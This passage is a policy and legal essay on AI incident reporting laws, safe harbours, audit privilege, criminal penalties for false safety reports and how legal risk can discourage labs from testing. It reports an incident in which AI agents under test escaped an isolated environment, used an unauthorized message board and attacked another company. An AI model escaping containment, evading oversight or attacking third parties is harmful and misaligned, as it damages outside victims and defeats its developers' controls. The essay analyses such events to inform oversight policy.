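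Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and other aviation workers. NASA removes names from the reports and has no power to punish the people who file them. The Federal Aviation Administration does have that power, but it agreed not to fine a pilot or suspend a licence for an unintentional violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days and had no other recent violations. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but that total doesn't show how many came from pilots who wanted to share a lesson and how many from pilots who feared the regulator had already seen the mistake.

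| Programme | What it can forgive | What it does not forgive |
|---|---|---|
| EPA Audit Policy | The gravity-based fine; a recommendation to prosecute the firm | Serious harm; repeat violations; crimes by individuals |
| Cartel leniency | Charges against the first firm to confess and its cooperating staff | Victims' losses |
| Justice Department corporate policy | Charges against the company | Profits from the crime; victims' losses; crimes by individuals |
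| Aviation reporting | A fine or licence suspension for an unintentional violation | Accidents; crimes; deliberate violations |

All four programmes operate alongside some threat of discovery, and the best evidence comes from cartels, where leniency itself increases that threat. None of them is evidence that firms will report their own serious wrongdoing just because an agency promises leniency.

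### When an incident report becomes evidence

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that AI agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that a follow-up by the research group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and about 700 had carried out the attack. An attack on another company leaves traces on the victim's computers, so OpenAI could hardly have counted on keeping it secret. If similar behaviour stays on a lab's own machines, the lab has a much better chance of keeping it secret.

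The disclosures became part of the case for punishing developers. At a Senate hearing on September 30, the law professor Paul Ohm said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in accounts of the incident would produce "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* why a prosecution would be difficult today. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, requires proof that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and no one at OpenAI had told the agents to attack.

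Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill to close this gap on October 1. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make a developer criminally and civilly liable for hacking by its agents if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agents could hack. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) also reports Murphy's view that executives could face prison.

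An honest report could give prosecutors evidence for both halves of that case. If a lab reports that its model broke into test networks, prosecutors can use the result to show that the lab knew the model could hack. If the lab then explains how an agent got past its controls, they can argue that its safeguards were inadequate. Reports of earlier incidents would also help them. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argued that after several such attacks no company could plausibly say it did not know what its agents could do.

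The words "should have known" reduce the advantage of hiding results, because ignorance would not be a complete defence. But proving what a lab should have known is harder than quoting what it wrote. The bill would therefore make candour riskier for labs unless Congress also protected the reports. More civil lawsuits would have the same effect. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules.

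### Protection in the AI Incident Reporting Act

Another bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), offers unusually strong protection. U.S. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, drafted it in June. It would give designated developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about events such as a model evading human oversight, the theft of model weights, or the discovery of a dangerous capability. They would also have to report near misses in which luck, rather than their safeguards, prevented harm.

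In return, no one could use the report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. Federal, state and local governments also could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, but they could act on it to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. Prosecutors could still pursue the underlying incident if they proved their case with information obtained independently of the report, such as the victim's own computer records.

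The protection covers the developer that submitted the report but does not mention employees, so prosecutors might use the report against the head of safety. It would not cover a system card that described the same hacking ability, because developers write system cards for the public. It probably would not cover ordinary test logs either, since a lab does not create them solely for the report.

The bill protects developers too much in one respect, because read literally it could shield them from prosecution for knowingly lying in an incident report. Prosecutors would normally charge such a lie under section 1001 and show the jury the report, but the bill prohibits using a report in any criminal case against the developer that submitted it. An exception allows officials to use reports to enforce the bill's own requirements, but section 1001 is a separate law. A court might reject the literal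 reading as absurd, but Congress could avoid the problem by adding one sentence that excludes knowingly false reports from the protection.

The Commerce Department could still impose a civil penalty of up to $2 million for breaking the reporting rules, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation. Moran's bill, like the Hawley–Murphy bill, will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends.

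### The right to stay silent

An American company cannot refuse to file an incident report on the ground that the report would incriminate it. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, and the Supreme Court declined to extend that protection to corporations in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that a person who keeps a company's records must produce them even if the records incriminate that person. Prosecutors may use the records against the person but may not tell the jury who handed them over.

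The head of safety can still refuse to answer questions personally. The Court explained in *United States v. Kordel* (1970) that a company with a duty to answer must find someone who can do so without self-incrimination. A law that required one named officer to sign every incident report could conflict with that officer's right against self-incrimination if the officer was under suspicion. Allowing the company to appoint a different signatory would mostly solve the problem.

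Governments can require some incriminating reports even from individuals. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring drivers in accidents to stop and give their names and addresses. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), it protected a man who had refused to register as a gambler, because the duty applied to a group the authorities already suspected of crime. Frontier developers run lawful businesses, so an AI reporting law looks more like the accident law, although a detailed account of failed safeguards reveals much more than a driver's name and address.

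The right to silence does not include a right to lie. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), the Court held that even a simple false denial of guilt can violate section 1001. An executive who fears prosecution can therefore stay silent and consult a lawyer, but cannot falsely tell an investigator that no incident occurred.

Companies have somewhat more protection in the European Union. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that the European Commission could demand facts and documents from a company but could not force it to admit an infringement.

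### Correcting a false report

A good leniency rule should protect developers that admit a problem and penalise those that lie about one. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose this combination in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Safe harbours would protect developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. Developers that misreported negligently or deliberately would face legal sanctions, and auditors approved by regulators would help catch them. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from the protection but also be subject to the sanctions.

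A legal safe harbour cannot prevent damage to a developer's reputation, so the proposal also suggests removing the developer's name before sharing a report with rivals, to reduce this damage. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers might still guess the name from the tests described. Because there are only a few frontier developers, readers often would. In a voluntary scheme, developers could also pay a deposit upfront and recover it gradually by reporting in good faith.

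One proposal is to model AI safe harbours on those in environmental and financial regulation. Copying the EPA's conditions exactly would leave out many AI reports, because the EPA gives no credit for violations found through legally required monitoring. Large AI developers must carry out the assessments their frameworks promise, so a lab that found a mistake during one might not qualify. An AI rule would need to protect prompt corrections even when the law required the assessment that revealed the mistake.

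The choice is clearest when a lab discovers an error in a report it has already published. Suppose the lab reported that a model had broken into two of 20 test networks, below its danger threshold of five. Months later, an engineer finds that the scoring software missed most of the successes and the true number was nine. By then, one of the lab's agents has broken into a customer's network.

Correcting the report would cost the lab $30 million in lost sales and new safeguards. It would also bring a $1 million fine for the careless original and add $50 million to the lab's expected liability for the break-in, because the true score helps to prove that the lab should have known the risk. The total is $81 million. If the lab stays silent, it has a one-in-five chance of exposure, in which case it pays the same $81 million and loses another $50 million in trust. Silence therefore costs $26.2 million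 on average. These figures are invented, but they show what a safe harbour can change:

| | Cost of correcting | Expected cost of silence | Extra penalty for concealment needed to make correction cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | $81 million | $26.2 million | More than $274 million |
| Safe harbour for corrections | $30 million | $26.2 million | More than $19 million |

The safe harbour removes the fine and the added liability but not the lost sales, so silence is still slightly cheaper for the lab. Adding a modest penalty for concealment would make correction the better choice. Raising the chance of exposure from 20 to 23 per cent would do the same, but without the safe harbour that chance would have to reach 62 per cent. If no break-in had occurred, the safe harbour would save the lab only the $1 million fine and would hardly affect its decision.

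Kolt and colleagues would also punish negligent misreporting, which could discourage the lab from admitting that its software was faulty. The safe harbour would have to cover careless errors that the lab corrects promptly, leaving the negligence penalty for errors that someone else finds.

The head of safety must decide separately whether to confess. If they have already knowingly repeated the false score in two federal filings, a correction would expose two crimes under section 1001, and each further filing would make confessing harder. A deadline like the EPA's 21 days, running from when any employee has good reason to suspect the error, would push the company to act before false filings accumulate. The law could protect employees who help correct the report within that time, but not anyone who knew the score was false when the lab first published it.

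## Would the threat of prosecution reduce safety testing, and would audit privilege help?

Because penalties for false reporting depend on what a lab knows, they give it a reason to test less. A lab that never runs a test has no bad result to report, correct or lie about. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, meaning that a firm tests, records or says less than it otherwise would because of legal risk.

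### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) model a seller that might test its product and publish the result only if the law does not make disclosure mandatory. They call this conclusion paradoxical.

This happens because a duty to disclose changes how buyers interpret silence. Without the duty, a silent seller may be hiding a bad result, and it cannot prove that it never ran a test. Buyers assume the worst, so the seller does better by testing and publishing. If the law forces sellers to reveal what they know, buyers infer from silence that the seller knows nothing, and they treat the product as average. The seller may prefer that to risking a bad test result. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) gives the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would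 have to publish all the findings.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, added the cost of testing, which varies from firm to firm. A firm that can stay silent gains more from testing than one that must publish everything, because it can publish good results and withhold bad ones. It also loses more by not testing, because buyers distrust every silent firm. More firms therefore test when disclosure is voluntary, but they conceal the bad results, so either rule can leave the public better off.

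This comparison favours a duty to disclose more strongly for catastrophic AI risks than for ordinary products. In the model, voluntary disclosure is useful because buyers hear more good news, but an official worried about biological weapons mainly needs the bad news. Still, a lab that finds a danger and keeps it secret may at least fix it, which it could not do if it had never looked.

Criminal law could further discourage safety testing. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can find out whether a firm has information, citing its power to compel testimony and issue subpoenas backed by criminal sanctions. The more reliably prosecutors punish firms that hide test results, the more a firm gains by not running the tests.

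### A lab decides whether to test

Suppose launching a new model without testing it for a dangerous capability is worth $200 million to a lab. A proper test costs $2 million. The lab thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the test will find the capability. If the test finds nothing, publishing the result reassures customers and raises the value of the launch to $210 million. If the test finds the capability and the lab reports it, delays and new safeguards reduce the value to $100 million.

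A lab with no duty to disclose will test. It publishes a clean result and says nothing about a bad one, so the launch is worth

0.8 × 210 + 0.2 × 200 − 2 = $206 million

on average, which is $6 million more than launching without a test.

Now suppose the law requires the lab to disclose any result, and the lab expects to obey. Testing is worth

0.8 × 210 + 0.2 × 100 − 2 = $186 million

so the lab does better by not testing. The duty to disclose has produced no disclosure.

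A lab that is willing to break the law could also test and hide a bad result. If the expected penalty for hiding it is P million dollars, this option is worth 206 − 0.2P. At California's maximum fine of $1 million, the lab would test and lie. Once the expected penalty reaches $30 million, the lab would stop testing rather than start reporting honestly. A lab that already had a bad result would report it only if the expected penalty exceeded $100 million, but a lab facing a penalty that large would not have tested in the first place. A threat of prison that the officers take seriously could change a lab's behaviour in the same way.

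A duty to test prohibits labs from choosing not to look for problems. For a proper test to be the lab's best choice, the expected penalty for skipping it must exceed $14 million, the difference between $200 million and $186 million. The duty should be easier to enforce than a ban on lying because a missing test report is much easier to notice than a false one.

But the lab can meet a vague duty with a weak test. Suppose it can spend $500,000 on a test that detects the capability only a quarter of the time when the model has it. The chance of a bad result falls from 20 to 5 per cent. If customers see that the test is weak and take no reassurance from it, the launch is worth

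0.95 × 200 + 0.05 × 100 − 0.5 = $194.5 million

so the lab prefers the weak test to the proper one. If customers cannot tell the difference, the weak test is worth $204 million, and the lab would choose it over no test even without a duty. The table assumes that customers can tell and that penalties are large enough to make the lab obey each rule.

| Rule | Lab's best choice | Average value |
|---|---|---|
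| No duty to disclose | Proper test; publish only a clean result | $206 million |
| Duty to disclose any result | No test | $200 million |
| Duty to disclose and to run some test | Weak test | $194.5 million |
| Duty to disclose and to run a specified test | Proper test | $186 million |

The figures are invented, and in one respect they are more pessimistic than Polinsky and Shavell's model. In that model, a test always has some value to the firm before subtracting its cost, even when the firm must publish the result, because buyers of an untested product already account for its average risk. A lab's customers have less reason to pay less for an untested AI model, because most victims of a biological attack would not be customers.

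Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should require disclosure, since firms could no longer respond by testing less. Their examples show that actual testing rules fall far short of this. American bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic. A testing rule for AI models could have similar gaps, and the models change much faster than these products.

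Making the lab pay for harm gives it another reason to test. Under strict liability, a firm compensates victims however careful it was, so it wants to know the risk to set its price. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same outcome in that case. This depends on the firm being able to pay. Friehe and Schulte show in *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability* that a firm not fully liable for the harm its product causes may seek too little information about that harm. A catastrophe could cost far more than a lab owns, so the lab would not bear the full loss.

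### What companies say after a lawsuit

Researchers have studied how legal risk changes what companies say far more than how it changes what they test. Most of this work concerns civil lawsuits by American investors. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008) examined companies involved in 827 class actions over their disclosures between 1996 and 2005. After a lawsuit, companies became less likely to forecast their earnings or discuss results with investors on conference calls. The forecasts they did make covered shorter periods and gave wider ranges. These forecasts were as accurate as before, so the companies could apparently still predict their earnings.

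A later study found this apparent chilling effect only in forecasts of good news. Billings and colleagues (2021), in *Does litigation change managers' beliefs about the value of voluntarily disclosing bad news?*, studied 654 lawsuits filed from 2001 to 2015. They too found fewer forecasts overall, but managers warned of bad news more often and earlier. Managers also issued more press releases about bad news and did not become less forthcoming on conference calls.

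The kind of lawsuit probably explains this. Investors in these cases typically complained that managers had failed to warn them in time, so companies had got into trouble for staying silent about bad news. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) reaches a similar result in a mathematical model, where the risk of being sued for withholding bad news leads managers to disclose less good news. A law that punishes labs for leaving out dangerous results could likewise make them more willing to report danger and less willing to boast about safety. A law that punishes only false statements gives them no such incentive to report danger, because they can comply by saying nothing.

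Changes in the law offer cleaner evidence than lawsuits, since a company that gets sued may have been in trouble already. Some American states made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on the company's behalf, and *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* finds that companies in those states then disclosed more, issuing more earnings forecasts and writing longer discussions of their results. Billings and colleagues describe two studies with the opposite result. Houston and colleagues (2019) found that managers gave fewer warnings of bad news after a Ninth Circuit ruling reduced the risk of lawsuits. Naughton and colleagues (2019) found less disclosure of both good and bad news after a different ruling reduced that risk.

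Companies can also change what they talk about. *Litigation Risk and Environmental Disclosure Decisions* (Robinson, Skinner and Wang, 2023) studied companies that had not been sued themselves but were in the same industry as a company sued over its environmental statements. They then talked more about future plans and less about past performance. They became more likely to publish an emissions target and less likely to publish their actual emissions. Outsiders can check last year's emissions, but nobody can yet show that a target for 2050 is false. The study found no evidence that the companies' emissions changed.

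This result rests on only seven lawsuits, but it is the most worrying one for AI. A system card can describe a lab's plans and commitments at length while reporting few test scores. A general ban on false statements would encourage labs to write such cards, which a list of required scores would prevent.

Companies have some reason to fear disclosure. *The Risks of Disclosure* (2015) reports that companies that said more in press releases and conference calls were more likely to do badly when investors sued them for fraud. Companies with worse problems may have had more to say, so the disclosures may not have caused the losses.

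### Companies that limited their own research

Some companies have gone further and restricted what their researchers could study. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, researchers at the tobacco company Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company closed their laboratory in 1984. DeNoble told Congress ten years later that managers had feared the findings would hurt the company in lawsuits.

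In September 2025 two former Meta researchers told a Senate committee that the company's lawyers had blocked or limited research into the dangers children faced in its virtual-reality products. They said the restrictions tightened after another employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research in 2021. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022.

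Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about what they write down. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote guidance from the legal website FindLaw about an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw. FindLaw warns that the email may later implicate the company "when a lawsuit arises", and Casper and colleagues point out that it says "when" rather than "if".

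They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), in which a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, which helped prove that the company had known of the danger. A cautious lawyer could conclude from the case either that Ford should have fixed the tank or that it should have run fewer tests.

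Casper and colleagues respond by proposing that governments require the documents, which would add a duty to keep records to the duty to test in the numerical example. If every developer must record its risk assessments and outsiders can examine them, a lab can no longer protect itself by writing nothing, and courts can compare its records with those of its rivals.

These episodes show that companies sometimes limit research when they fear its results, but not how often. They also aren't evidence about criminal penalties in particular, because the main threat to Philip Morris and Ford was civil lawsuits, and Meta also had to fear regulators and bad publicity. A criminal penalty for lying would not have covered closing a laboratory or leaving an email unsent.

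### Wilful blindness

Deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge under other laws as well as Section 1001, through a general doctrine called wilful blindness. The Supreme Court set out its two requirements in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Recklessness or negligence is not enough.

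In this case, a Hong Kong company called Pentalpha bought a deep fryer made by its competitor SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but did not mention that it had copied SEB's fryer. The lawyer found no infringement. The Court held that a jury could find that Pentalpha had blinded itself to SEB's patent. This was a civil case, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law, and judges now use the Court's definition in criminal trials.

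An AI executive could do something similar. Suppose early results suggest that a model can probably help make a biological weapon. The head of safety cancels the full test, hires an outside evaluator without mentioning the early results, and signs a report saying that the model lacks this capability. Prosecutors could argue that the head of safety knew the statement was false.

The doctrine has much less effect on the lab in the numerical example. That lab put the chance of finding the capability at 20 per cent, which is hardly a high probability. It also took no unusual step to avoid the truth, since it only declined to buy a test that no law required.

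Wilful blindness is also not an offence by itself, because prosecutors must still prove a false statement. If the lab writes "we did not test for this capability", that is true whatever its reason for not testing. The doctrine therefore covers executives who suspect the truth and then deny it, but not those who have no suspicion and decide not to investigate.

A legislature could go further by punishing a failure to take reasonable steps to find out, as Britain does with the managers whom online services name to its regulator. Such an offence would cover a lab that skipped the test. It would also make carelessness a crime, and careful executives might worry that, after a disaster, a jury would judge their steps unreasonable.

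### Would SB 53 stop labs from talking about catastrophe?

California's SB 53 already raises a version of this problem without any criminal penalty. When Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, some people who wanted stronger AI regulation objected to its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They argued that because the ban applies only to companies that discuss such risk, the safest course is to say nothing. An executive who privately believes that AI could kill millions of people might decline to say so in an interview. The pressure to stay silent would be greatest when most people disagreed with that view, since an unpopular opinion is easier to attack as misleading.

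Defenders of the law replied that the ban comes with a requirement that large developers publish frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, so they cannot avoid the subject. They argued that once a company has to disclose details, a penalty for dishonesty does more good than harm. They also said companies had reasons to avoid talking about catastrophe long before the law existed.

Both sides are right, one about required disclosures and the other about voluntary statements. A lab has to produce the required documents, so the ban on false statements mainly affects whether it tells the truth in them. Executives don't have to go on podcasts or write blog posts, so there the ban can only discourage them from speaking. The good-faith exception should protect a sincere warning that has some basis, but a company lawyer may still prefer that the executive avoid the subject.

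Much of what the public knows about how dangerous lab leaders think their technology could be comes from candid remarks in interviews and essays. A criminal version of the ban would discourage such remarks more than the civil ban if it covered them, because the speaker would risk prison. A legislature could avoid most of this effect by limiting the crime to knowing falsehoods in required reports. But an executive who lied in an interview would then face only the civil ban, or fraud charges if the lie deceived investors.

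### Warnings that help a rival

Aside from legal risk, a lab may also withhold a true warning to avoid revealing its capabilities to competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) starts from Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped other companies protect themselves, but competitors also learned from it that Anthropic had built a model capable of finding such flaws.

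In Ding's model, a lab finds proof of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning is always true. Software companies and other defenders respond by reducing the danger. A rival lab decides whether to speed up its own research, which it wants to do if it thinks the first lab is ahead but still within reach. Dangerous findings are more common at advanced labs, so a warning also suggests that the lab publishing it is advanced.

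An advanced lab has more to lose if the rival speeds up. In Ding's numerical example, the benefit of issuing a warning is worth 4 units to the lab. A race costs an advanced lab 3 units and a less advanced lab 1. Preparing the warning costs something too, and this cost varies at random between 0 and 12. If the rival speeds up after about 61 per cent of warnings, an advanced lab issues one only when preparing it costs less than

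4 − 0.61 × 3 ≈ 2.2

while a less advanced lab does so up to a cost of about 3.4. Two labs with the same evidence and a preparation cost of 3 would therefore behave differently, and the more advanced one would stay silent.

No penalty for lying can change that decision, because neither lab lies. A law could require the lab to publish the finding and punish it for failing to do so. But in the example, 70 per cent of dangerous findings come from advanced labs, and the rival wants to speed up whenever it thinks the first lab is at least 60 per cent likely to be advanced. If every finding became public, the rival would always speed up. Paying labs to publish warnings can backfire in the same way. When Ding raises the benefit of a warning from 4 to 7 units, more labs give warnings, but the rival speeds up every time and an accident becomes more likely than if nobody could warn.

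Letting labs warn defenders confidentially works much better. Ding adds a private channel that reaches slightly fewer defenders:

| | Public warnings only | Public and confidential warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that report a dangerous finding | 18% | 31% |
| Other labs that report one | 28% | 33% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 8% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | −0.16 |

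The percentages follow from numbers that Ding chose, so only the direction of the effects matters. Ding acknowledges that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement affected OpenAI's release schedule. The evidence that labs react to one another's progress in general is better. OpenAI reported that it began working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

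The model supports keeping some reports confidential, as California does with incident reports and summaries of internal use. But it does not account for the loss of outside scrutiny, which a regulator would have to replace with its own inspectors.

### State laws on environmental audits

Audit privilege is meant to reduce the chilling effect by keeping a company's internal audit from being used as evidence against it. Oregon passed the first such law for environmental audits in 1993, and more than twenty states had followed by the end of the decade. Many of them also granted immunity, a form of leniency that waives penalties for violations a company discovers in an audit, reports and corrects. Unlike immunity, a privilege can protect a company that never reports what it found.

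Under Oregon's audit privilege law, a factory that audits its own compliance can label the result an environmental audit report, and courts and agencies generally cannot use the report against it. The factory loses this protection if it claims the privilege for a fraudulent purpose, or if the report reveals a violation and the factory does not promptly start to correct it. The privilege also does not cover data that the law requires the factory to collect, such as pollution readings required by a permit, or anything a regulator learns independently.

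Supporters of these laws argued that an honest audit is a list of the company's violations written by its own staff, so a company that expects prosecutors and its neighbours' lawyers to read it will order a vaguer audit or none at all. They added that, because inspectors visit rarely, the public loses more from missing audits than it gains from the few that prosecutors use.

The EPA opposed the laws. It argued that a privilege encourages secrecy, can hide evidence of crimes and leads to long disputes over which documents it covers. The agency preferred the penalty reductions in its own Audit Policy and a promise not to ask routinely for companies' audit reports. It could also pressure states, because they need its approval to run federal pollution programmes. Texas and several other states narrowed their laws after the agency objected.

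### Did the privilege lead to more audits?

The evidence that companies needed audit privilege is weak. In a 1995 survey of American companies by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90 per cent of those that carried out environmental audits said one reason was to find and correct violations before government inspectors did. The few large and medium-sized companies that did not audit mostly saw no need to, and concern about confidentiality was among their least important reasons.

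These answers suggest that the threat of enforcement encourages companies to examine themselves, at least when inspectors might find the problem anyway. That condition may not hold for AI. Neighbours can see a factory's smoke, but outsiders may have no way to discover what an unreleased model can do. A lab that expects no inspection lacks the main motive that the surveyed companies gave. The survey also relied on self-reports, and few managers would admit to avoiding audits in order to stay ignorant.

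A comparison between states is more informative. In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves the legislatures that had passed these laws, published a review that included a survey of manufacturing plants. It found no significant difference in auditing between plants in states with and without privilege or immunity laws. Some of the laws were only two or three years old, and plant managers may not have known about them, in which case the laws could not have encouraged them to audit.

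Later research has had trouble isolating the effect of the laws because states did not adopt them at random. In *State Adoption of Environmental Audit Initiatives* (2006), the economist Sarah Stafford studied why some states adopted them and others did not. If states with influential industries were more likely to pass such a law, their factories might have differed from other states' factories even without it. *Fostering Regulatory Compliance* (Khanna and Widyawati, 2011) linked environmental auditing at large American companies to better compliance with the Clean Air Act. That link is a good reason to want audits, but it does not establish that companies audit because the results can stay secret. It may also exist because well-run companies both audit more and pollute less.

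### Hospitals and computer break-ins

Hospitals have a more carefully drawn privilege. Doctors and nurses may hide mistakes if a patient's lawyer can read their reports, so Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005. A hospital can send reports and analyses of errors to a patient safety organization, which studies them and suggests improvements. Courts generally cannot order anyone to hand over this "patient safety work product".

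The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record or other information that exists separately from the safety system. If a nurse gives ten times the correct dose of a drug, the patient and prosecutors can still get the chart showing the dose, but a discussion of why two bottles looked alike can stay private. A judge can release protected information for a criminal case after examining it in private and finding that it contains evidence of a criminal act, is material to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

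Hospitals have claimed the privilege for reports that state law required them to make, on the grounds that they also sent the reports to a patient safety organization. The supreme courts of Kentucky, in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), and Florida, in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), ruled that this does not make a mandatory report secret.

Hospitals seem to value the system. In 2019 the federal health department's inspector general reported that more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and that 80 per cent of those hospitals said the feedback had helped prevent errors. These are the hospitals' own opinions, and no comparison shows how many errors they would have reported without the privilege. Nurses also have less to gain from hiding a mistake than a lab has from hiding a result that could stop a launch.

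A badly designed privilege can make records worse, as it has in computer security. After a break-in, American companies often have a lawyer hire the investigators, hoping that the privilege for legal advice will cover the findings. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, investigators and insurers about the practice. They found that lawyers sometimes told investigators to leave out recommendations or to write no report at all, because a document that helps engineers fix the problem looks less like legal advice.

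AI labs can use the same method today. If a lab's lawyers commission a test, they may claim that the results are privileged. The Supreme Court limited that claim in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), which held that the privilege protects communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts. A lab could withhold a letter to its lawyer describing the test, but an employee who knew the score could not refuse to state it just because it was also in the letter.

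### Protecting the analysis and not the facts

The hospital law is the best of these templates for AI because it separates the facts of an event from later analysis. Suppose a test shows that a model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a biological weapon. The model version, questions, answers, scores and testing time are facts, which the law could require the lab to record and show to the regulator. An engineer's memo about why the safeguards failed, what else might be wrong and which repair to try first is analysis, which the law could generally keep out of lawsuits and out of cases about the danger itself.

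In the numerical example, a privilege that covered the facts would remove the discouragement to test. The lab would return to the top row of the table, where it tests properly, publishes a clean result and withholds a bad one. A privilege that covered only the analysis would not remove the discouragement, because a bad result would still cost the lab $100 million in delays and safeguards. The duty to run a specified test has to overcome that cost. The privilege would help only by letting engineers write frankly about results that the lab must produce anyway.

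The regulator should be able to read the analysis as well, even where it cannot use the analysis to punish the lab. Otherwise the people best placed to notice the same fault at several labs would never see the analysis. Labs would be tempted to call a score "analysis" to keep it privileged, so the law should list the facts that a lab must record when it runs a test and state that no privilege covers them.

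The hardest case for audit privilege is a prosecution for false reporting. If an engineer's memo warns the head of safety that a published score is wrong, the memo may be the only proof that the head of safety knew. A privilege that covered it would make the crime almost impossible to prove. The law should therefore let a judge release such a memo when there is other evidence that someone knowingly falsified a report. Some engineers might then write less, but an executive who reads the memo and corrects the score has little to fear from it.

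## Would criminal penalties make reports of AI evaluations more honest?

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. A criminal ban on knowing falsehoods would cover only some of the many choices a lab makes in turning an evaluation into a published claim. An engineer's memo can prove that an executive knew a score was wrong, but a safety report can mislead readers even when every score in it is right.

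### From a test to a published claim

Suppose a lab wants to know whether a new model could break into company networks. It chooses a test, such as a set of 40 simulated networks, and a version of the model to run on it. Testers give the model tools and instructions, decide how many attempts to allow, and score the results. Someone then compares the score with the lab's danger threshold and writes a conclusion.

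| Step | False statement | Misleading truth | Honest error | Could an outsider detect the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of test | Describing a test the lab never ran | Reporting an easy test and omitting a harder one | Choosing a test that misses the relevant skill | Can criticize a published test, but cannot see an omitted one |
| Model version | Saying the lab tested the final version when it tested an earlier one | Giving scores for an early version without saying that later training made it stronger | Loading the wrong version | Sometimes, by testing the released model |
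| Elicitation | Claiming ten attempts per network after allowing one | Giving the one-attempt score without mentioning that more attempts would raise it | Giving the model a faulty tool | Sometimes, by getting more out of the released model |
| Scoring | Recording break-ins as failures | Giving an average that hides success on the hardest networks | Using software that misses some break-ins | Rarely, without the logs |
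| Conclusion | Saying the score was below the threshold when it was above | Saying "we found no evidence of danger" after a tiny test | Misreading the statistics | Often, if the report gives the results and the threshold |

The effort put into elicitation can change a result as much as a falsified score would. Suppose the model has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into each network on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. A lab that allows one attempt will see the model break into about 10 per cent of the networks. If the lab allows ten attempts and counts any success, it can expect

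1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

With a danger threshold of 50 per cent, whether the lab calls the model dangerous depends on the number of attempts allowed. Both figures are true, but the higher one, from more attempts, is usually more relevant because a real attacker can keep trying.

A lab can also mislead readers with true statements about small tests. A model that fails all 20 attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of 14 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. The lab could truthfully report no successes, and many readers would conclude that the model cannot do the task.

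In April 2025, Meta advertised a high position for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, which it mentioned in a note to its announcement. Researchers noticed that the downloadable version behaved differently, and it later ranked far lower. Meta replied that it experiments with many variants. The claim concerned quality rather than safety, but a lab could make a misleading safety claim in the same way.

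Outsiders can't repeat many of the most important safety tests. OpenAI explains in a technical report that when it measures hacking ability, it switches off some safeguards so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. The public gets a version with the safeguards on, so a researcher who sees it refuse a request learns little about whether the lab's score was right. Outsiders also can't test a model that a lab uses only internally unless the lab gives them access.

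### Late reports and a disputed safeguard

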